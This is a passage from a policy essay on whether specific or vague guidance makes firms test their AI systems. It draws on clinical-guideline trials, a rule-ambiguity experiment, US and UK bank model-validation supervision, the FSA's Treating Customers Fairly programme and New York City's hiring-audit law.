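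Four of the researchers rated the recommendations, and their agreement was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One had also collected data in the doctors' practices, and so may have had some idea of which recommendations doctors ignored. Controversy, vagueness and changes in routine together explained only 17% of the variation in compliance.

Even so, the study has an advantage over the surveys of AI testing. The doctors recorded individual decisions instead of describing their general habits, and a trained observer who watched four of them at work kept records that mostly matched theirs.

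### The case for rewriting guidelines

In *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific*, Michie and Johnston (2004) made the much bolder argument that the simplest and most cost-effective way to get people to follow guidelines is to rewrite them to specify who should do what, when, where and how.

Michie and Johnston call the evidence for this "ample", which seems too strong. Apart from the Dutch study, it comes largely from general psychology, such as findings that people remember concrete statements better and are more likely to change their behaviour if they have a specific plan. They also note that, in an overview of 41 systematic reviews of ways to get doctors to follow guidelines, none of the studies had tried just changing the guidelines' wording.

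Their own attempt at rewriting is more persuasive. They tried to rewrite the main recommendations of a schizophrenia guideline to say exactly who should do what. The guideline came from the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England. In two cases they couldn't tell what NICE wanted. In one, it was unclear whether staff should encourage patients to use day hospitals or merely offer them.

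Anyone who tried to rewrite NIST's outcome on monitoring as instructions would immediately face the choices that NIST deliberately left open. But a regulator that believes it has told firms what to do could learn a lot by spending an afternoon trying to rewrite its own guidance this way.

### Trials of different wordings

Researchers can avoid the problems of the Dutch study by writing two versions of the same advice and randomly assigning each person to receive one, but few have done so. *How can we improve guideline use?*, a review of the features that might make doctors use a guideline, found 18 relevant studies among 1,348 search results, and only one was a randomised trial.

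The experiment closest to AI testing, summarised in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, is about ordering medical tests. Shekelle and colleagues gave doctors written descriptions of patients with back pain and either a specific or a non-specific guideline. The doctors had to decide whether to order electrodiagnostic tests, which measure how well nerves and muscles work. Doctors with the specific guideline ordered more tests for the patients who needed them and fewer for the patients who didn't.

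Shekelle's result suggests that specific guidance can help people put their effort in the right place, at least when the people who wrote it know where that is. This is better evidence for precise wording than a simple increase in testing would have been, because a bank could double its number of AI tests by checking its meeting-summary tool every week while still ignoring its credit model.

In *Words matter*, Michie and Lester gave 84 users of mental health services either NICE's original public guideline on schizophrenia or a version with the same content in plain, specific language. People who read the new version had stronger intentions to follow the advice and felt more able to do so, but they didn't report understanding it any better. The researchers couldn't measure whether participants went on to follow the advice. They also made the language both simpler and more specific, so either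 change could have produced the result.

A larger and more recent trial found no effect. Kharel, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Choosing Wisely recommendations in reducing physiotherapists’ intentions to refer*, randomly divided 473 physiotherapists into three groups. One group read two short recommendations from a campaign against unnecessary care, another read longer versions, and the third read neither. All then read about three patients with back pain and chose tests and treatments.

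The short recommendation on scans was that physiotherapists should not request imaging for patients with non-specific back pain and no signs of a serious cause. The longer one added that the findings were unlikely to help with treatment and that physiotherapists should explain this to the patient instead. Intentions to order scans or to use electrotherapy, the subject of the other recommendation, did not differ significantly between the two versions, or between reading either version and reading nothing.

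Three features of the trial may explain why its result differs from Shekelle's. The short version was already fairly precise, since it named the action and the patients, so the trial mostly tested whether adding reasons and an alternative makes a clear instruction work better. About 80% of the physiotherapists also described themselves as very or extremely knowledgeable about imaging guidelines, so exact wording shouldn't do much for them if it helps mainly by telling people how to do something unfamiliar. And the trial could easily have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points between physiotherapists who read recommendations and those who didn't.

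The result casts doubt on relying on what people say they want. The longer versions were based on an earlier survey of 215 physiotherapists, *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, in which respondents said they were more willing to follow detailed recommendations. Kharel and colleagues put the difference at 13% for recommendations that were detailed and positively framed and that offered an alternative. But when physiotherapists had to choose treatments for imaginary patients, the longer versions made no detectable difference. The respondents who told the FCA that they lacked guidance may have been right, but their complaint doesn't show that they would test more if they got it.

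Professionals don't always want more detail. *How can we improve guideline use?* includes a survey of 756 physicians, which found that strong evidence and the flexibility to adapt recommendations to local conditions encouraged the use of cancer guidelines. In another of its studies, dermatologists preferred concise recommendations, which are hard to make both detailed and flexible.

Sometimes the problem is the guidance writer's own uncertainty. *Evidence-informed language* surveyed medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries on how they interpret the wording of recommendations, including the "weak" ones that guideline writers use when the evidence is uncertain. Some common phrases led respondents to intend to treat too many patients or too few. Guideline writers themselves disagree on how often they expect doctors to act on a given phrase.

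The survey's proposed remedy is to describe the patients most likely to benefit. An AI regulator could do something similar even without a validated test to prescribe. For instance, it could say that leakage testing matters most for chatbots that can look up customers' accounts and hardly at all for tools that can access only public documents. Firms would then know which systems to test first, though they would still have to work out how.

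### Rules that nobody enforces

The medical studies provide little evidence about temptation, because a doctor usually has no personal reason to ignore a recommendation on sore throats. A firm can save money by skipping an expensive test. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) studied rules that cost people money to follow.

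In their online experiment, American participants had to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until they finished. The rule in the instructions was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Participants knew that nobody would punish them for breaking it. Going straight through the red light could save them about ten seconds, or 50p.

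When the light changed straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. For another group, the light turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12, and only 39% waited for green. With about 200 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 9 and 29 percentage points. The yellow light did not change the number who drove through on red, so the whole drop came from people who waited nine seconds and then went on yellow, which saved them at most three seconds, or 15p.

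Most participants followed a clear rule even though it cost them money and they faced no penalty for breaking it. Many stopped following it when ambiguity gave them an excuse. The simple model of deterrence doesn't explain this, because without a penalty everyone should have gone through the light, whether or not the rule was ambiguous. Molleman and colleagues asked another 1,606 people about such behaviour and found that ambiguity made them disapprove less of bending the rule. Vague guidance may therefore discourage testing, even when testing is voluntary and unchecked, by making it more comfortable to do nothing.

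There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, someone who gives up 50p to obey a pointless rule might not give up £60,000. Second, the wording of the rule never changed. "Wait until the traffic light turns green" is exact, and the ambiguity came from a situation the rule didn't seem to be written for, since American traffic lights don't turn yellow between red and green.

Exact rules on AI will probably still leave many borderline cases. Suppose a law requires a company to test each new model before release, and the company first offers the model to 50 selected customers as a "preview". A literal reader might count this as a release, but a manager facing a deadline has an excuse to say it isn't one.

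Other people's behaviour mattered about as much as the yellow light. With the ordinary light, 58% of participants waited for green when they had not watched anyone else first. Only 39% waited when they had first watched someone go through on red after nine seconds. Watching someone obey the rule raised the figure to 64%, a difference small enough to be chance. Combining the yellow light with a person who went on yellow reduced compliance no further than either did alone, which suggests that some people needed only one excuse not to wait for green.

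Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, also found that wording and social norms interact. In their experiments, exact rules and general standards had similar effects on compliance unless people had information about the social norms. This seems to conflict with the traffic-light result, where ambiguity mattered even when participants saw nobody else. The reason may be that everyone already knows what other people think of running a red light, whereas Feldman and Harel's participants may have had no such shared understanding.

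If so, regulators need to be careful about what they publish on firms' behaviour. The anonymised case studies that respondents wanted from the FCA might help establish a norm. But every bank can also see from the Bank of England's survey how many others don't monitor their AI. A compliance officer could use that figure to ask for a bigger budget, or a manager to argue that the bank is no worse than average.

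### From individuals to firms

A family doctor can follow most recommendations within a consultation. Testing an AI system usually takes money, several people and access to the system, so more can prevent a firm from following even a clear recommendation. The Dutch figures hint at this difficulty, since doctors followed only 44% of recommendations that required them to change their routines, and ongoing monitoring of a chatbot is almost by definition a new routine. Doctors may follow clear advice much more often than vague advice partly because complying takes them little effort.

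Professional norms, however, might make vague wording more harmful in AI than in medicine, because AI teams have less shared knowledge with which to interpret it. Clinicians can interpret "if clinically appropriate" by drawing on years of medical training and asking a colleague next door, whereas a team of software engineers, statisticians and lawyers has less common training to help it interpret "appropriate fairness testing". This seems most plausible for newer tests, such as those for data leakage, and less so for credit models, which banks have validated for years.

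Firms also process guidance differently from individuals. A compliance department can decide that a vague phrase means a monthly check and give every team the same specific instruction, in which case the original wording would hardly matter. But the firms in the PRA's review generally hadn't done this for monitoring, so even large organisations don't reliably turn vague guidance into specific instructions.

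*Reversing the pipeline?*, a study of how English local councils use NICE's public health guidance, offers some evidence from outside finance. Council staff complained that the recommendations were abstract and described outcomes instead of activities. One official wanted to know "what activity would give you that outcome". The same complaint could be made of NIST's framework. The staff also asked for case studies and practical examples, much as the financial firms did. But both groups were saying what they would find useful, and nobody gave half of the councils a rewritten version to see whether they acted differently.

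The biggest difference is that the medical researchers had a standard for good decisions. Shekelle and colleagues could count unnecessary tests because they had decided in advance which imaginary patients needed one. Nobody has an equivalent standard for whether a chatbot's financial advice is fair. If a regulator prescribes a fairness test before a good one exists, firms might comply very well with a test that finds nothing, and this would count as a success in any study that measures only compliance.

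### A trial that regulators could run

A regulator could test how wording affects what firms do. It could write to 400 firms with customer-service chatbots and ask a random half to monitor their chatbots regularly. The other half would get a specific instruction to have someone outside the development team read 200 randomly chosen conversations each month and record the number of wrong answers. Compliance would be voluntary for both groups, and both letters would include the same information about inspections. Six months later, the regulator would ask all 400 firms for their records.

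With 200 firms in each group, the trial could fairly reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. That is smaller than the effect of the yellow light and about half the gap in the Dutch study. A third group, given the vague instruction and a free, worked-out method, would show whether firms need a specific instruction or just some help.

The regulator would need a better measure than firms' own accounts. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines*, a review of trials in health care, describes a hospital experiment that randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. Cleaning staff who didn't know the purpose of the comparison then measured how much soap and gel people used. The signs varied in the reasons they gave for washing hands, not in how specific they were, and the review's estimate of the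 effect was too uncertain to rule out no difference. But measuring soap use avoids relying on doctors' own reports of whether they wash their hands. For chatbots, the equivalent would be dated logs of the conversations that reviewers had read.

Independent testers could also go through a sample of the same 200 chatbot conversations and count the errors that the firm's reviewer missed. This would be worthwhile because a reviewer can follow every instruction and still do poor work. The same is true of editing a document, the task that Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) chose for their experiment in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*. They hypothesised that specific instructions combined with monitoring would increase compliance but harm performance and trust, while specific instructions combined with an appeal to good faith would make people more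 committed.

A regulator as large as the FCA should have less trouble finding enough firms than explaining to those that got the vague letter, and to their customers, why it had written a more useful one and not sent it to them.

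## Principles enforced by supervisors: bank model validation and fair treatment of customers

American bank supervisors have told banks to validate their models since at least 2000, mostly in general terms, and they send examiners to check whether the banks do. In 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) told firms to measure whether they were treating customers fairly, then assessed 96 of them. Both sets of guidance were worded about as loosely as NIST's, but supervisors checked whether firms followed them.

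### What American examiners looked for

For 15 years the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default.

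The guidance divides validation into three parts. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's new car loans will default within a year. To judge the model's conceptual soundness, validators read the developers' documents, ask why they chose its variables, compare the method with alternatives, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the incoming data is still accurate, compare the results with another model or a credit bureau's data, and track how often loan officers overrule the model. A high rate of overrides often means that the model needs revision.

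Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. For 1,000 such loans, the model predicts 30 defaults. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the actual number will usually fall between about 20 and 40 (30 ± 1.96 × √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97)). If 52 borrowers default, the bank has to investigate whether the model left something out. But in a recession many borrowers default together, so this range would be too narrow, and somebody has to judge whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from the economy.

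Model validation depends on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. Validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes. They also need influence. A bank could meet a rule requiring an "independent reviewer" by appointing a junior analyst with no influence, but under the supervisors' guidance an examiner could ask for cases in which the validators' objections had changed a model.

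The bank makes most of the other choices. It picks the tests, sets its own thresholds for acceptable error, and monitors at a frequency "appropriate to the nature of the model". The guidance is more specific on a few points, and an examiner can check most of them quickly. Banks should review every model at least once a year. They should keep an inventory with the names of the people responsible for developing and validating each model, and the dates of completed and planned validations. An examiner could see from the inventory that the car-loan model hasn't been validated since 2019, for example, without understanding how the model works. Internal auditors should also check these records.

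The same principles applied to models that banks bought. If a vendor wouldn't show its code, the bank could still vary the inputs, compare the model with others, and check its predictions against the bank's own loans. Supervisors described these tests 15 years before most firms in the British survey reported relying on vendor assurance.

### How guidance acquired force

SR 11-7 contained no penalties, but its covering letter said that supervisors, as well as banks, would use the guidance to assess how banks managed model risk. The letter, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) passed on to local banks, also told all banks to make their policies consistent with the guidance. The OCC gave its examiners a handbook booklet on model risk.

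An examiner who found weak validation could record it as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's management then had to fix. Supervisors could back this up with their general powers to stop unsafe or unsound banking. A bank that had interpreted "appropriate" too loosely could find this out at its next examination and learn more precisely what the word meant.

It is hard to say how much testing this produced, because examination findings are confidential and outsiders can't count how many banks validated their models before and after 2011. Large banks clearly have validation departments. But the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that many of the activities they described were already common industry practice, so the guidance may partly have recorded what the better banks were doing. For some banks, binding capital rules also explicitly required validation. I would still expect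 fewer validators if no examiner ever asked to see their work, but I have no before-and-after figures to support that judgement.

Experience before 2011 is a reason not to expect too much from supervisory guidance. The OCC issued guidance focused on model validation in 2000, yet Black writes that the financial crisis revealed significant flaws in the risk management of all large financial institutions, including inadequate risk models.

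### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's letter announcing the change, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites advances in modelling and 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

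The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the old title and the three parts of validation, but much of the rest is looser.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | All banks that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| **Models** | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic |
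| **Review of each model** | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model's purpose, method and changes |
| **Inventory** | Includes responsible people's names and validation dates | Includes enough information to understand the risks |
| **Generative AI** | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The agencies now write that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", a position they had already put into their regulations in 2021. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But the tone has changed. The 2011 guidance uses the word "should" repeatedly, while the new guidance uses it once, in a footnote about generative AI.

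That footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank's own risk management should determine what controls these systems need. Other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, are still covered. An American bank therefore has more official advice on validating its loan-scoring model than on testing a chatbot for its customers.

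The old guidance also offered little help with chatbots. It covered only methods with quantitative output, which arguably excluded a tool that drafts letters, although the agencies wanted a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches too. KPMG reports that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The replacement could eventually provide some of the missing evidence about SR 11-7. If banks keep reviewing every model each year, habit or self-interest probably explains their testing better than pressure from examiners does. If reviews become rarer, the reason will be less clear, because the agencies removed the yearly interval and reduced the guidance's force in the same document.

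### Britain's narrower version

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk. It applies only to British banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The regulator's *PS6/23* (2023), its response to a public consultation, confirms this scope. A building society that uses the standard capital formulas is therefore not covered, even if it runs many AI models.

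Even a specialist writing in a commentary published by the trade body UK Finance couldn't tell whether the statement covered only models used for capital or any model in the bank. The specialist asked technical officers at the Bank of England, who confirmed that the principles apply to all models.

Supervision under SS1/23 has not yet produced enough monitoring, in the view of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). In October 2025, about a year and a half after the statement took effect, the PRA complained that firms monitored AI models too rarely. This counts against the idea that firms will test properly whenever a supervisor enforces a principle. But the PRA found the problem by checking what firms said against their policies, which a questionnaire would not have done. The PRA had updated SS1/23 by August 2026.

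### Treating Customers Fairly

One of the FSA's 11 broad principles for firms required them to treat customers fairly. The FSA built a programme called Treating Customers Fairly around that principle, with six outcomes for firms to deliver. Firms had to demonstrate those outcomes through management information, the figures and reports that managers use to run the business. Each firm chose its own figures. An insurer, for example, might track how many rejected claims it later had to pay.

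The programme required firms to be making the necessary changes in a substantial part of their business by March 2007. The Financial Services Authority's *FSA announces progress made on TCF and sets further deadline* reported that 93% of major retail firms and 41% of small firms had met that deadline. By March 2008, firms also had to have measures in place to test whether they were treating customers fairly. The Financial Services Authority's *Treating customers fairly* (2008) reported that only 13% of the 96 firms in the sample (about 12) had them.

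The two groups of firms differed, and the second task was harder, but the difference in results looks a lot like the one in the 2026 survey, where nearly every firm had an AI policy and about half monitored their systems.

The 13% figure is also more reliable than most survey results. FSA staff read the reports sent to senior managers, interviewed the people who produced and used them, and often listened to customers' calls or read their files. Other staff then reviewed the assessments for consistency. If the FSA had only asked firms whether they measured fairness, the figure would surely have been higher, because many of the firms that failed had plenty of measurements.

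The firms had often measured the wrong thing. Some counted how promptly they answered complaints, which is weak evidence of whether the answers were fair. Others relied on satisfaction surveys with questions such as whether the branch was clean, even though customers can be satisfied with an insurance policy that will never pay out.

Vague wording was partly to blame. The FSA found that many firms didn't really understand what they had to do until they started preparing their own information. If it had specified what to measure, fewer firms would have confused customer satisfaction with fair treatment. But the FSA had already published examples of good and poor practice, a guide to management information, and a list of common themes from its early assessments. It also blamed late starts and senior managers who left the work to a project manager or the compliance department. The firms that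 did best could explain how fair treatment affected people's bonuses.

The FSA responded mostly with warnings, deadlines and more visits. It asked to meet the boards of several firms, sent specialist teams to follow up at three, and made one firm commission a report from an outside expert. By June 2008 it had referred one firm to its enforcement division. It also published another set of examples and stressed that they were "not minimum standards".

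Firms had until the final deadline of December 2008 to show that their measures were in use and that the results were good. The FSA thought about 80% of the sample could still meet that deadline. It planned to assess a new sample in early 2009 and publish the results that September.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) never carried out that exercise. In November, it announced that it would test fair treatment as part of firms' usual supervision from January (Financial Services Authority, 2008). Davies, in *Why Treating Customers Fairly is here to stay*, defended the decision against another writer's "obituary" for the programme, and attributed it to the difficulty of arranging 100 assessments. The new approach may well have been tougher. According to InsureReinsure, supervisors would compare firms' own information with what they learned from listening to calls and sending mystery shoppers,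 then give each firm a risk score. But the FSA gave up its chance to find out whether a year of pressure had raised the figure from 13% to close to 80%.

### The verdict after the crisis

After the failure of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, defended the principles-based approach in a speech reported in *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach*. In a speech on 12 March 2009, however, he said that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles" and warned that "people should be very frightened of the FSA". *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change*, a note by the law firm Katten, quotes the 2009 speech at length.

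Sants proposed keeping the principles rather than replacing them with a detailed rulebook. The FSA would still judge firms by the results of their decisions, now under the label "outcomes-focused regulation". The bigger change was in how it checked firms. The FSA was hiring 280 more specialists and supervisors, a 30% increase, which implies that it had roughly 930 before. To check how firms treated customers, Sants now thought mystery shopping and branch visits were a better use of resources than detailed reviews of high-level management information, which firms had spent much of the previous two years learning to produce.

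Black's account of the crisis distinguishes the FSA's principles from its supervision. Treating Customers Fairly was "very far from light touch", but the FSA treated the big banks differently. Politicians worried about losing business to New York, and supervisors mostly checked that a bank had the right systems and procedures, leaving business decisions to its managers. The FSA's plan for Northern Rock called for "close and continuous" monitoring, but supervisors' contact with the bank was remote and ad hoc, while the rest of the FSA assumed the monitoring was happening. Surveys now find the same gap between policy and practice in firms' use of AI.

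Black suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was not principles-based enough. This argument is slightly convenient, because any failure of principles can be blamed on poor application. It is more persuasive here because the same regulator, with the same 11 principles, supervised shops' and households' dealings with finance far more closely than it supervised the big banks. Detailed rules also failed in the crisis, so the crisis is little evidence that precise wording would have been enough.

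The FSA became more demanding about individuals. It had long required people in certain senior posts to get its approval, but the process was largely administrative. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts and rejected 25. A named executive who has sat through such an interview is likely to take more interest in whether a test happened than a committee with shared responsibility, though nobody seems to have measured the effect on testing.

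### What it costs to check

Examiners can supply much of the detail that a principle leaves out. If a bank's policy says that staff monitor a fraud model "regularly", an examiner can tell the bank that it needs to do so monthly, which gives it something close to a precise requirement for its own model. The inventory identifies who has to respond, and examiners check at the next examination whether they did.

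This takes a lot of staff. If one assessment like the FSA's takes 20 working days, assessing 96 firms would take about nine people working for a year. Assessing 10,000 firms once would take about 900, nearly as many supervisors as the FSA had before its expansion. Few agencies responsible for AI outside banking could do anything similar. New York already leaves part of the checking under its hiring rule to the public.

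Frontier AI developers are a more promising case for supervision because there are so few of them that an agency could visit every one. A more likely problem would be a shortage of people who can tell a good dangerous-capability test from a bad one and are willing to work for a government salary.

### Rules that nobody published

The more detail examiners supply, the more they are making rules. The PRA consulted the public on SS1/23 and published its response, but there was no public consultation before an official told the UK Finance author which models the statement covered, or before an examiner told a bank that its monitoring was too infrequent. The bank may comply even if it thinks the examiner is wrong, because it will need the same supervisor's approval for other things. Its competitors may never hear about the decision, or may hear an inaccurate version from a consultant.

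Black describes the fear that principles let regulators punish firms in hindsight, with no detailed rules to constrain the regulators. Sants's plan to make "judgments on the judgments of senior management" would not have eased that fear. The American agencies' promise not to criticise banks for departing from guidance partly answers the objection, whether or not they intended it to. But it also weakens the process that made SR 11-7 more definite in practice than its text, because a bank that hears no criticism of its monitoring doesn't learn what its examiner considers "appropriate".

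Regulators can publish some of these expectations without making them compulsory. Before the crisis, the FSA introduced a system for confirming guidance written by industry bodies. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could rely on it as a defence against enforcement, but the FSA would not use the guidance against firms that did something else. For AI, a trade body could write guidance on how often banks should check different kinds of model, and the regulator could confirm the parts it accepted.

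## Prescribed tests in practice: hiring audits, federal agencies, card payments and cyber certification

If firms leave AI tests undone because the guidance is vague, they would be expected to run tests that a rule specifies. New York City's bias audit, the US government's minimum practices for its own AI, the card industry's security standard and Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme are all more specific than the outcomes NIST lists, though only the first two concern AI. Compliance with each of the four has been patchy at best.

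### Looking for New York's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have a hiring tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't define whether a violation is counted per tool, applicant or job posting.

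In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked which audit reports and notices a job seeker could find. About four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After removing false positives, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

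The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, since the law applies only if the tool's output has enough weight in the decision. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

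New York's rule specifies the audit calculations exactly but is much less clear about who has to do them. Some employers did more than the rule required. Four that had no New York openings at the time published audits anyway, and one published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That complies with the rule, but nobody knows whether the people now reading those applications are less biased than the software was.

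In a longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-ups from 2024. A few of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the yearly requirement was clearly not producing yearly audits from every employer that had started.

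### Two complaints in two years

DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, has relied on complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

Filing a complaint was difficult. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

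DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. Both reviews started from companies that had published something, so they missed any employer that used a covered tool and ignored the law altogether.

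Part of the explanation is that the city gave the job to an agency that wasn't equipped for it. DCWP's then commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also described an "education-first approach". But DLA Piper reports that the department didn't use help it already had, neither following its own enforcement workbook nor consulting the city's technology office when deciding on potential violations.

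DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Without doing either, the department seems unlikely to discover widespread non-compliance. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could but rarely did.

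With so little checking, the penalty gives employers little reason to comply. If an employer has a one in 1,000 chance of paying the full $547,500, its expected penalty is about $550, surely less than an independent audit costs. The deterrence model predicts that exact wording will do little when checking is this rare. New York's low numbers fit that prediction, but because of null compliance they can't confirm it.

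Enforcement may now get tougher. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a DCWP with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. A city council bill introduced in May would also create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal. If the audit rule stays as it is and many more audits appear in 2027, better checking will be a much more likely cause than the rule's wording.

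### What the published audits measured

Prescribing a test also creates an incentive to do the least work that counts as one. In 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of those auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function rather than the tool, so their audits reveal nothing about how the tool treats women or Black applicants.

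Real records have problems too. The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to share results from the same analyses. This isn't necessarily a breach, but a reader can't tell how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

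In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and their ratio would be 0.6. In this worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8, although they acknowledge that applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

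The figure of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law that a lower ratio suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't use it as a pass mark, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 may be giving plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. In a related set of interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market do worse than that. Several had clients who paid for an audit and, once it was done, declined to publish it despite the duty to do so.

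Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, which is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 2.3% of ratios were that low. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and each report has 30, about half of all reports will contain at least one low ratio by chance (1 − 0.977^30). Some employers do publish low ratios, and the interviews remain the best evidence that others hide them.

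The formula left less room for interpretation, but auditors still disagreed about how to apply it. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, also list data quality and the choice of metrics among the law's unsolved problems.

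Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law names, so this work was unlikely to catch discrimination by age or disability. That omission is serious because the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a company, iTutorGroup, whose system automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit of the same system could have reported perfect ratios for sex and race. Some firms nonetheless treat the audit as proof that their systems are unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

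### Federal agencies and the April deadline

The US government has also set testing requirements for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, first set minimum practices for risky AI in its 2024 memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, under a new administration, OMB replaced that memorandum but kept many of the practices, which now apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that could significantly affect people.

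Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the people who use it, and give those affected a way to appeal. They must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI. According to the National Law Review's summary of the memorandum, an agency must stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. These requirements are more exact than "test as appropriate" because they specify what kinds of work to do and when, but each agency still chooses its own tests and decides what result is good enough.

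The deadline was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. It reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had completed all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department had also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The deadline seems to have been effective there, although a completed field shows only that someone entered an answer.

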